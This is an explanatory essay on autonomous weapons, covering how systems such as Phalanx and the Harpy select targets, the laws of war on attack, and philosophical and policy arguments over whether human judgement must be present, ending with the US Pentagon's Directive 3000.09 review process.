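# Human judgement in autonomous weapons, and whether narrow, interpretable systems can be exempt

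## What autonomous weapons are and what the law asks of an attacker

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision on each one. Navies have used automatic guns of this kind since about 1980 to shoot down missiles heading for a ship. Armed forces now also have small aircraft that circle over an area, look for a certain kind of target and dive on it. Since 2013 governments have debated whether to ban or restrict autonomous weapons, mostly in Geneva, among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The protocols of this 1980 treaty limit arms such as incendiary weapons, booby-traps and blinding lasers.

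The Pentagon's definition is almost the same, but its full wording, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), adds that a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can watch and override it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, explains how these weapons work in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Once a person has switched the weapon to autonomous operation (activation), readings from its surroundings trigger the attack. Sensors measure heat, speed, shape or electromagnetic signals, and the weapon compares the measurements with a target profile, the set of readings or features that it treats as marking a target. A match leads to an engagement, which is one use of force against one target.

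None of this requires artificial intelligence, so there are disputes over whether some simple weapons count. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because the victim's presence sets them off and no person intervenes. The Pentagon leaves mines out of its directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The lawyer Aurel Sari agrees with the Pentagon about mines, arguing in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that a mine only reacts to whatever disturbs it and does not choose among possible targets.

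More fundamentally, Sari also finds that most definitions depend on the word "select", yet no authoritative account exists of what selecting a target involves. If an operator orders a weapon to find enemy tanks of a certain type and the weapon finds one, the operator chose the category and the weapon chose the tank, so one could fairly say that either or both selected the target. In 2018 Britain used this ambiguity to suggest that automatic ship's guns do not really select targets, because they detect them using parameters that a controller has set. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Tan was still writing about a term whose meaning no one could agree on. Sari records that the chair of the Geneva talks had reworded the draft description of autonomous weapons the month before.

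### What the definition leaves out

A remotely piloted aircraft is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because its crew watches a video feed, picks the target and fires. The aircraft may hold its course and land by itself, but the definition covers only autonomy in selecting and attacking targets.

The term also does not cover a weapon that attacks a target a person has already chosen. Some guided bombs fly to coordinates that someone entered beforehand. Some missiles home in on the emissions of one radar that an operator has located, using their sensors only to improve their aim. The Pentagon calls such weapons semi-autonomous. But Sari points out that the same missile would select its own targets if the operator let it attack any radar of a given type within an area.

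Decision-support software is further removed from an autonomous weapon because it applies no force. The American programme Project Maven runs image recognition over drone video and satellite pictures and marks objects for human analysts. Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data to suggest targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compares the two technologies. An autonomous weapon carries out a targeting decision that people made earlier in general terms, while the software informs a decision that a person has yet to make. So a weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks the civilian unless something stops it, but the same mistake by the software causes harm only if a person believes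 the output and acts on it.

That extra step protects civilians only to the extent that the person checks the machine's output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept such output without enough checking, can make the step a formality. Blanchard and Bruun also show that the same equipment can be autonomous in one mode and not in another. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has found, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target on its own.

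### One engagement by a ship's gun

Phalanx, the best-known autonomous weapon in service, is a radar-guided 20-millimetre Gatling gun mounted on warships to shoot at whatever gets past their other defences. The US Navy first installed it in 1980, on the USS Coral Sea. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds. The gun is automated because a missile flying near the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds, which leaves little time to respond. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, describes guns of this class as built to respond faster than any human can react.

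People do most of their part before a missile appears. Engineers write the program that separates threats from other traffic. Those who set up the weapon can also restrict where it shoots. Raytheon, the manufacturer, lists programmable "no-engage sectors" among the features that a gun defending a site on land should have. The ship's crew then picks a mode at a panel near the gun or in the combat information centre, where officers direct the ship's defence. In manual mode, the system identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires. The crew activates the weapon by switching it to automatic mode, in which it can fire without an operator.

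From there the sequence runs by itself. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a technical description of the gun, gives the order:

1. A search radar sweeps the surroundings.
2. The radar detects an object.
3. A tracking radar follows it.
4. The computer evaluates whether the object is a threat.
5. The gun fires.
6. The system assesses whether it has destroyed the target.

The Phalanx gun both fires and ceases fire automatically, according to the *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* page of the Federation of American Scientists. The operator can intervene only by using a manual override to break off the engagement. It is unclear how much this override helps when there are only a few seconds to use it, and accidents with defensive systems have added to the doubt.

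A later version shows how the human part can change with the target. The Block 1B model, which the Navy first fitted in 1999, can also engage helicopters and small fast boats. *Last line of defense*, a page from the manufacturer, RTX, explains that this model has an infrared sensor and control stations where operators can track and identify a target by eye before the engagement. It makes sense to add visual identification along with these targets, because a speedboat may have fishermen in it. An anti-ship missile, by contrast, is a military objective by nature, meaning an object that is military in itself, and hardly anything else approaches a ship the way it does.

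U.S. policy already treats guns like this separately. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense waives that review for operator-supervised weapons that target objects, not people, to defend bases, crewed ships or similar platforms from sudden or massed attacks.

### A weapon that searches

A loitering munition is an unmanned aircraft with a warhead that flies to an area, circles there and dives on a target when it finds one. Sari's main example is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries makes for destroying air-defence radars. Before launch, its operators load a library of hostile radar signals and define the search area. The Harpy can then search for about two and a half hours. It compares every emission it picks up with the library and dives on a source that matches, without further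 human confirmation. If the radar goes silent before impact, the weapon breaks off the attack.

Phalanx stays with its ship and shoots at approaching objects, supervised by a crew who know roughly what is around them. The unit that launches a Harpy may not know where the radar is or whether there is one in the area, and hours may pass between activation and strike. Sari stresses that the Harpy's task is still easy in one respect, because it recognises its target by the hostile signal that makes it a target.

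Looking for a type of vehicle is harder. Sari adapts the example of the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli firm Rafael whose software learns the appearance of a target type before the strike. Normally an operator assigns each bomb its own target. In Sari's hypothetical, the operator instead sends the weapon to search an area for mobile air-defence launchers and self-propelled artillery in unknown positions. The weapon detects candidates, classifies them, ranks those that qualify and tracks the one it will hit. It relies on visual features to indicate whether an object is a military objective, and a harmless object may share them.

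Weapons of this last kind are not yet the norm. According to an ICRC paper, militaries mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians, and an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. In the same paper, the ICRC warns that militaries are relaxing these practices by using the weapons against more kinds of targets, in more kinds of places, and in swarms.

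### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rules on attack are mainly in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, and most of them also bind, as customary law, states that have not joined the protocol. Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac summarise them in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) under the headings of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

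Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at combatants, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. An attacker may not target fighters who are surrendering or who are disabled by wounds or sickness. An object is a military objective if, by its nature, location, purpose or use, it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. An object's status can therefore change. When an army requisitions a civilian truck to carry soldiers to the front, the enemy may attack the truck for as long as that use lasts. Once the truck goes back to its owner, it is a civilian object again, though its shape and heat signature have not changed.

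Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. An air-defence radar is a military objective whether it stands on an empty hilltop or beside an occupied apartment block, but an attacker may have to delay or forgo an attack on the one beside the apartment block. The military advantage also depends on the circumstances. Destroying a radar on the route of tonight's air raid offers a greater advantage than destroying an identical one in a sector where nobody plans to fly.

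The rule of precautions binds the people who plan or order an attack. They must make every feasible effort to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so the rule requires effort rather than a guaranteed result. Suppose a commander could attack a radar with either of two loitering munitions, one that an operator can recall after launch and one that cannot be recalled. The ICRC argues that in some circumstances the commander must use the one that can be recalled. Lawyers disagree about when the attacker must verify the target if the weapon itself finds it.

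Article 36 of the protocol also requires a state that is developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Boulanin and colleagues list weapons that fail this review outright, including those a treaty already bans, such as poison, and those that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. Reviewers of an autonomous weapon need to be able to predict what it will do in normal use. The ICRC adds that a weapon whose software keeps learning needs a new review whenever the learning changes how it selects or attacks targets.

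### The question in dispute

With most weapons, whoever fires has a particular target in mind and can apply these rules to it. A person who activates an autonomous weapon usually does not know which object will set off the strike, or exactly where and when. In the ICRC's reading, that person must therefore make sure beforehand that every strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. This is manageable for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, but it may well be impossible for a weapon that targets trucks near a town.

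Whether the law requires human judgement is disputed, and Boulanin and colleagues describe two readings. On the first, the law regulates only effects, so armed forces may use any mix of people and machines as long as the results are lawful. On the second, the law also requires people to do the evaluating. The difference matters most for a machine that performs well, because even a flawless strike would fall short under the second reading if no person had done the evaluating.

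Human judgement here means a person's assessment of whether an attack is lawful and right in its circumstances. People can exercise it at design, when they write the target profile; at activation, when they decide to use the weapon in a given place; or at engagement, when they assess a single target. The question is what a person must judge, and when, for it to be permissible for a machine to kill.

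Some campaigners and philosophers hold that a machine may never decide to kill a human being, however accurate it becomes. Others, including the United States, hold that existing law is enough and that commanders supply the judgement when they decide to use the weapon. Many governments and scholars think the context determines how much judgement is needed and when, so the requirements differ for a gun at sea and a drone over a city. Another proposal would exempt narrow systems, which are weapons built for one task against a small, fixed class of targets, as long as their design is interpretable and their users keep them within tight bounds. A design is interpretable if a person can follow and check how the system gets from input to output. Phalanx, when used in open water against missiles, is the obvious candidate.

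## The view that a machine may never decide to kill

Some opponents of autonomous weapons hold that a machine should not decide to kill a person even if it never picks the wrong one. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, took this view to the United Nations in 2013 as its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. The campaign group Human Rights Watch defends it in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025). Most criticism of autonomous weapons instead concerns mistakes. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the critics' core objection is that computers lack human-level judgement, so the weapons will not reliably tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Better machines could answer that objection.

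### What judgement consists of

Human Rights Watch defines judgement as the ability to reach considered decisions or reasonable conclusions from the information available, which it says requires human reason and reflection. The examples that opponents give help show what a machine would lack, which the definition alone does not.

An attacker is expected to read other people's intentions. Fighters in many current wars wear no uniform, so an attacker has to work out from behaviour who is fighting. Seeing a weapon is not enough to establish this. The philosopher Robert Sparrow notes in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that men in many parts of the world carry weapons as a matter of honour, and that children climb on decommissioned tanks in playgrounds.

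Recognising that an enemy is out of the fight is also difficult. A weapon might learn to detect a white flag, or armies might agree to carry electronic "surrender beacons". But a wounded fighter may have had no chance to surrender, and Sparrow points out that one separated from his comrades can look just like a soldier lying in ambush. A warship holed below the waterline, with its whole crew busy keeping it afloat, may have the same radar profile as one about to fire.

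Judgement also includes knowing when to doubt oneself. Some authors propose that a weapon should contact an operator whenever it cannot resolve a situation. Sparrow replies that recognising a hard moral question takes the same ability as answering it, so an army that cannot trust a machine to answer such questions cannot trust it to know when to contact an operator. This seems too strong. A weapon could stop and contact its operator whenever a target match is weak or a person comes into view, without understanding why that matters. But it would catch only the doubtful cases its designers had foreseen.

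Another argument appeals to mercy. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, held his fire when an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but this man looked to him like a fellow creature. The laws of war allowed the shot. Heyns called such cases "it's lawful, but it's awful" moments. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) retells the story from a collection of similar cases by the philosopher Michael Walzer.

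A person who judges also acts for reasons. A deliberate killing may be murder, self-defence or a lawful act of war, depending on intentions, rights and legitimacy. Sparrow argues that no set of rules for sorting these cases captures why murder is a great evil, and that people understand this through a whole network of moral and emotional responses.

A machine might one day pass a test of whether it can read intentions or recognise surrender. Its behaviour would not show that it had mercy or acted for reasons, because it might hold its fire in all the right cases without feeling pity or having any reason of its own. Opponents who want a requirement for human judgement that outlasts technical progress therefore base it on mercy, on acting for reasons, or on who is accountable for the killing.

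### Human dignity

Heyns argues that a killing respects the victim's dignity only if whoever decides on it understands what a human life is worth, and that machines cannot understand this. By this argument, a machine that decides to kill violates the victim's dignity, even when the victim is a combatant whom a soldier could lawfully have shot. The argument concerns how a killing comes about, whatever its result, so Human Rights Watch holds that the objection would stand even if the machines made no errors.

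Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School, supports the second premise by arguing that people know the value of a life because they are mortal and have lost others. Heyns also described the victim's side: someone facing a machine becomes an object to destroy and cannot make any appeal, "futile or not", to the enemy's humanity. Human Rights Watch adds that a target profile for people replaces them with proxies such as weight, heat or sound, which it calls digital dehumanisation. Developers reduce the victims to data long before the attack, and nobody considers them as individuals when it happens.

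One objection is that accepted weapons understand nothing either. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates usually does not know whom it will kill, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If an autonomous weapon is likewise a tool, then the officer who launches it decides to kill, and officers do understand what a life is worth. Sparrow finds no reason in the victims' anonymity to condemn autonomous weapons but not missiles. Heyns's wording is compatible with this reply, since he asked that "a human being somewhere" take the decision to use lethal force, and the person who activates the weapon fits that description. One could object that this person never considers the individual who dies, but the same objection would apply to the officer who fires a missile.

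Sparrow still thinks that autonomous weapons are wrong, but for a different reason. He follows the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that people must treat their enemies as persons even in war. What this requires depends partly on convention. For example, mutilating a corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though it causes no suffering. Ideas of what counts as mutilation change over time. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill, and argues that sending one therefore also expresses contempt for the enemy.

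Sparrow admits that relying on convention leaves the case "much weaker than critics might prefer". A reply in the same journal, *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), calls the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Sparrow's argument also depends on public revulsion, which can fade. If people came to think of these weapons as they now think of artillery, his argument would lose its basis, but Heyns's would not.

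### The responsibility gap

In an earlier paper, Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft under the control of a sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had its reasons, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime. Sparrow asks whom they should charge here, and argues as follows:

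1. A war is just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for this attack if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it has learned to act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander cannot fairly answer for it either, because a machine that really chooses its own targets is not carrying out the commander's choice.
4. The machine cannot answer for it, because punishment requires someone who can suffer.
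5. So it is wrong to use such a machine in war.

Sparrow defends the first premise as the least that people owe an enemy. He argues that killing someone when nobody will accept responsibility treats that person like vermin, and that the relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He compares the machines to child soldiers, who can choose and act but do not fully understand the morality of what they do. When child soldiers kill civilians, nobody can properly be held responsible, because their commanders do not control them and it would be unjust to punish the children.

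Most critics attack the premise about commanders. They argue that an artillery officer is responsible for shells that land off target, knowing that some will, so a commander could likewise be responsible for an autonomous weapon. Sparrow accepts this for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He thinks it fails for a machine that makes its own decisions, because the commander would then take the blame for the machine's choice. It is hard to say when a machine would count as making its own decisions, and Sparrow leaves the nature of this autonomy "somewhat mysterious".

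*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* objects that the argument rests on an incoherent assumption. If the machine is enough of an agent to take a decision away from the commander, it should presumably bear some of the blame. If it is not an agent, the decision still belongs to the people who built and launched it. Sparrow's best answer is the example of child soldiers, who do seem to fall between the two. But children have desires and understanding of their own, and a target-recognition program probably has neither. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* instead disputes the premise that machines are unfit for punishment.

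Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree that someone must answer for every action in a war. They suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This eases the worry about fairness, because the person has agreed to take the blame. But Sparrow thought the relatives of the dead deserved to know both who was responsible and why the machine chose that person, and the signatory can tell them only who was responsible.

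Human Rights Watch makes a legal version of the argument. Commanders are criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. An operator who could not foresee what a machine would do may not be responsible under that rule, and nobody can punish the machine. Suing the manufacturer is also difficult, at least in the United States, where defence contractors are generally immune. Legislators could close some of these gaps. A state could make it an offence to activate a weapon without good grounds for predicting what it will do. The commander would then be responsible for their own act of activating it.

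### The duty to exercise discretion

The international lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti start from administrative law, the rules that bind officials when they use state power over individuals. In a 2014 working paper, *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, they observe that most wars are now between states and non-state groups, with no limit in space or time. They argue that this kind of war is more like a state exercising executive power over individuals than a contest between armies.

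*The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016) completes the argument. Officials who hold executive power over individuals must exercise discretion, which means considering the case in front of them. An autonomous weapon applies an algorithm that somebody fixed before the case arose, so a state that kills with one has not exercised discretion and has acted unlawfully. Lieblich made the same case at the Geneva talks in 2016, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*. By the same reasoning, an official who must decide each deportation on its merits may not write a formula and apply it to every file without reading the files, even if the formula usually gives the right answer.

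Unlike the dignity argument, this one depends on what a government owes to people it has the power to kill, not on what machines can understand or feel.

The best objection is that armies already rely on a commander's discretion when soldiers have little of their own. The philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an order exists to spare its recipient from weighing the matter again. A gunner whose commander tells him to shell a map reference exercises hardly any discretion, and soldiers are required to disobey only manifestly unlawful orders. If the commander's discretion is enough for the gunner's shell, it might also be enough for an autonomous weapon, as long as the commander considers the particular area and time before activating it. Lieblich and Benvenisti answer that the duty to exercise discretion is constant and continues until the attack, but that would also count against long-range missiles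 that nobody can recall.

The argument also fits some wars better than others. It is persuasive for a drone over an occupied city, where the state governs the people it may kill. A battle between two navies is much more like the old contest between armies, so the comparison with officials is strained there.

### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, the philosophers Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make two objections to letting machines decide to kill. The first is that machines can only follow rules, and nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules, so machines will make moral mistakes that a person of good judgement would avoid. Many philosophers accept the premise about moral judgement, but the claim that machines can only follow rules fits hand-written programs better than systems that learn from examples.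 In any case, the objection hardly applies to a machine that makes no mistakes.

Their second objection does cover such a machine. A soldier might hate an ethnic group and join the army to kill its members, but kill only lawful targets. A sociopath might obey every rule but be indifferent to the moral reasons behind them. Either might kill exactly the same people as a decent soldier would. Most people would still think it wrong to send such soldiers to war deliberately, which suggests that the reasons for a killing matter as well as its result. A machine cannot act for moral reasons at all, so there is something wrong with sending one to kill, even if its record is perfect.

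Critics can reply that armies already contain people with terrible motives, and that their victims are no worse off because of those motives. Purves and colleagues answer that failing to screen out a few sociopaths is different from a policy of recruiting them, and that deploying autonomous weapons would be a policy. This is a fair answer, but a rifle has no reasons for killing either, and nobody objects to rifles on that ground because the soldier who fires one has reasons. The objection therefore works only if the weapon makes some of the choices the soldier would otherwise have made.

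Purves and colleagues accept that their objection has an odd consequence for landmines. It does not apply to an ordinary mine, because the mine does not choose its victims. If engineers added sensors so that the mine could spare civilians, it would begin to choose, and the objection would apply. Purves and colleagues do not conclude that armies should prefer the cruder mine. They think the lack of right reasons always counts against a weapon, but other considerations, including fewer mistakes, can outweigh it. Their conclusion is therefore not categorical, although writers on both sides often treat it as categorical.

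### Human rights law and the freedom not to shoot

The human right to life forbids arbitrary killing. Police may therefore use force only when it is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine could not meet these conditions because it cannot calm someone down or negotiate. In war, however, a killing is usually arbitrary only if it breaks international humanitarian law, so a machine that complied with the rules of distinction and proportionality would not violate the right to life on that ground.

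The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on the subject, went somewhat further in 2019. It said that states should not use autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless they had established that the use conformed with the right to life. This put the burden of proof on states but did not ban the weapons. A year later the committee was stricter about protests, saying that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against an assembly.

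The military lawyer Michael Schmitt, replying to an earlier Human Rights Watch report, argued that a ban would add nothing because a weapon that cannot meet the legal standards is already unlawful. This is a good reply to the claim that machines will break the existing rules, but it does not apply to the view that machines should not kill even when they follow the rules.

Shany and Shereshevsky make that second kind of claim. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons would obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. On their reading, those laws permit soldiers to kill lawful targets but never oblige them to. Orwell was free to hold his fire, but a weapon that attacks whatever matches its target profile cannot choose to do so. Replacing soldiers with such weapons would therefore mean killing every lawful target the weapons could find, when soldiers kill only some of them.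 The people under attack would also lose any hope that someone might spare them. Shany and Shereshevsky conclude that a person must be able to intervene in each attack.

They base the argument on choice rather than compassion, because anyone who counts soldiers' pity in favour of human control must also count their anger and cruelty against it. They also offer a legal basis for it. When two bodies of law apply to the same situation, the more specific one normally prevails, and in combat that is international humanitarian law. But humanitarian law does not address whether a person must control each attack. They argue that human rights law can fill this gap, as some scholars think it does for privacy in wartime, though they doubt that states will agree.

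A designer might answer Shany and Shereshevsky by programming the weapon to hold its fire in cases like Orwell's. They concede that this would weaken their argument, but see few signs that any state plans it. Another difficulty is that they require only that the operator be formally able to refuse, so an officer who approves every recommendation of a targeting program without looking still counts as having chosen. This requirement is easy to satisfy and may protect few people. They also accept that other considerations can outweigh the case for human choice, particularly if autonomous weapons turn out to reduce suffering dramatically.

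A believer in an absolute rule cannot make that concession, so they must explain why civilians should die for the principle. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that there is a powerful reason to use machines if they kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Sparrow replies that no one may negligently kill two civilians for every ten combatants just because others kill three. That is true of a soldier who could have killed none, but it is less convincing for a government that must send either soldiers or machines and expects both to kill civilians. Sparrow would have to answer that people have a claim against being killed in certain ways, and that saving others does not cancel it. Whether one accepts this depends on how much one thinks the number of deaths should count in war, which philosophers have not settled.

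### Flawless machines and unmanned targets

The arguments differ in what they would still rule out if the machines never made a mistake, and in whether they apply to weapons that strike only missiles or unmanned equipment.

| Argument | Applies to a flawless machine? | Applies if the only targets are missiles or unmanned equipment? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot read intent or recognise surrender | No | Hardly, since a missile cannot surrender |
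| Dignity (Heyns, Asaro) | Yes | No, because nobody is a target |
| Contempt for the enemy (Sparrow) | Yes, while the public sees it that way | No |
| Responsibility gap (Sparrow) | Yes, if the machine really chooses | Only to accidental deaths, and only if the machine really chooses |
| Duty of discretion (Lieblich and Benvenisti) | Yes | No, because the state is not using power over an individual |
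| Right reasons (Purves and colleagues) | Yes, but other reasons can outweigh it | No |
| Freedom not to shoot (Shany and Shereshevsky) | Yes, but other reasons can outweigh it | No, because there is nobody to spare |

So even the firmest opponents have little reason to forbid a ship's gun from shooting at missiles over open sea. Accidents complicate this slightly, because the gun could mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile and kill people. Then it matters again whether the machine could distinguish the two and who is responsible for the error.

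Weapons that strike crewed objects are a harder case. The Harpy, for example, can dive on a radar with operators inside. Its design may be simple enough for its commander to answer for it, as for artillery, so its use would be acceptable under Sparrow's argument about responsibility. It would not be acceptable under Heyns's argument about dignity, because the operators are human, just as infantry are, and no person decided to kill them in particular. An exemption for simple designs would therefore address concerns about responsibility, but to address concerns about dignity, the exemption would have to depend on whether people are in or near the target.

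The campaigners' proposal is narrower than the dignity argument implies, because it would regulate some autonomous weapons instead of banning them all. Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 organisations, and wants a treaty with three main parts. The first is a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. By this the campaign means that people must understand and influence each attack enough to answer for it. The second is a ban on autonomous weapons that by their nature operate without such control, and on those that target people, which the Red Cross also wants to ban. The third is a set of rules to keep all other autonomous weapons under human control, such as limits on their targets, area and time of operation, and a requirement that operators understand how they work. Human Rights Watch counts at least 129 countries that support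 negotiating a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations.

Under this proposal a gun like Phalanx could probably stay in service, subject to rules. Human Rights Watch notes that existing systems of this kind have had limited targets, areas and periods of operation. The Harpy might stay too, because its target profile describes a signal and not a person. But it could still kill people whose lives no human had weighed individually. The campaign can defend this as a practical compromise, but not easily on Heyns's premises.

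In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow counts a weapon as autonomous only if it is complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. He excludes Phalanx as merely automatic. On that definition, his objection would not apply to a narrow system if people could tell in advance what it would attack, even if the target had a crew.

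## The view that existing law is enough and commanders supply the judgement

One reply to several arguments against autonomous weapons is that the officer who launches the weapon has already decided to kill. The United States bases its policy on this idea, and Russia and Turkey defend versions of it. They hold that international humanitarian law already binds the people who plan and order attacks, whatever weapon they use. A commander may not use a weapon in a particular place without good grounds for thinking that its strikes there would be lawful. On this view, a ban would mostly rule out weapons that armed forces could use lawfully.

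Before launching a loitering munition that hunts radars, the commander has to find out whose radars are in the search area, whether civilians live near them and how long that information will stay accurate. The commander then sets the search area and flying time to match, or calls off the launch. Nobody needs to approve each strike after launch. The commander exercises human judgement when activating the weapon, relying on choices that engineers made when they designed it.

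### What the American directive covers

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the first version, reproduces the revised text with a commentary in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). The directive sorts weapons by what the operator chooses. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its designers intend it to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A missile is therefore semi-autonomous if an operator sends it to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks, but autonomous if it may attack any tank of a particular model in the area.

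Scharre calls the definition of a target group the most significant clarification in the directive's 2023 text, because the term had caused considerable confusion. Sari raised the question of who selects the target when an operator names a category and the weapon finds an example. For American purposes, the definition means that the weapon selects it.

The directive sets requirements but bans no particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, corrects news reports that US policy forbids lethal autonomous weapons. The policy also binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

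### Judgement without control of each shot

The central requirement is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon kept this phrase unchanged in 2023, and American diplomats have relied on it throughout the Geneva talks. In a 2018 paper for those talks, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. For example, a ship's crew might leave the tracking of missiles entirely to a machine but keep the decision to switch the gun to automatic fire. An officer sending a weapon to look for trucks near a town would have far more to consider.

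The word "judgment" matters too, because many campaigners and governments would prefer "control". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the American phrase requires people to take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. Someone must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate alone. No rule requires a "human in the loop", meaning a person who selects each target or group of targets.

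Control of a weapon and judgement about its use do not always go together. An operator who presses a button whenever the screen recommends it controls every shot but may be judging very little. A commander who has studied an area for days and then launches a weapon that nobody can recall has given up control but has exercised judgement, and the American position is that the law requires this kind of judgement.

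Other provisions restrict what a commander may leave to the machine. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other limits that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further operator input. The 2012 version limited only the time, and Scharre concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Operators must be trained in what the weapon can and cannot do, and its controls must show them clearly what it is doing. Whoever authorises or operates it must follow the law of war.

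A commander cannot tell from any of this how much judgement is enough. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition. Suppose an officer wants to let a weapon search a large district, with two villages in it, for six hours. The limits on time and area fit the officer's intentions, because the officer intends a long, wide search. The law of war might still forbid the attack, but the words "appropriate levels" would add little to that law.

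Defenders can answer that the law already uses open terms such as "feasible" and "excessive", and that a fixed level of human judgement would be too strict for a ship's gun or too lax near a town. This is a good argument against one level for everything, but the Pentagon could still publish different levels for different classes of weapon, and others could then check whether a commander had met them.

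### Testing and senior review

The Pentagon relies on a review process to turn the general requirement into decisions about particular weapons. It works as follows:

1. Officials record whether the weapon needs senior review. If its designers intend any of its modes to be autonomous it normally does, with exceptions for some uses, such as supervised defence against missiles.
2. Before formal development, three people examine the design: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They verify that it allows for human judgement, that the weapon will keep to its limits, and that the plan for using it accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. Lawyers carry out a preliminary review.
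3. Testers try the hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts to the weapon. They also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
4. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official on the panel. The three check the test results, the training and the final legal review, and verify that programmers can quickly correct unintended behaviour.
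5. After fielding, the service that owns the weapon watches for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing. If the algorithms, targets or environment become substantially different from what the panel approved, the weapon needs a new senior review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. Scharre points out that the list of officials who may request a waiver used "and" in the 2012 text but uses "or" in the 2023 text, so in theory one official can now ask without the others.

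The 2023 revision also softened the standard for testing, which now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected rather than "ensure" that it will. The Pentagon must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. The new wording is more realistic, because no test could guarantee a weapon's behaviour in every situation. It also lets the Pentagon decide what confidence is sufficient and how many mistakes are acceptable.

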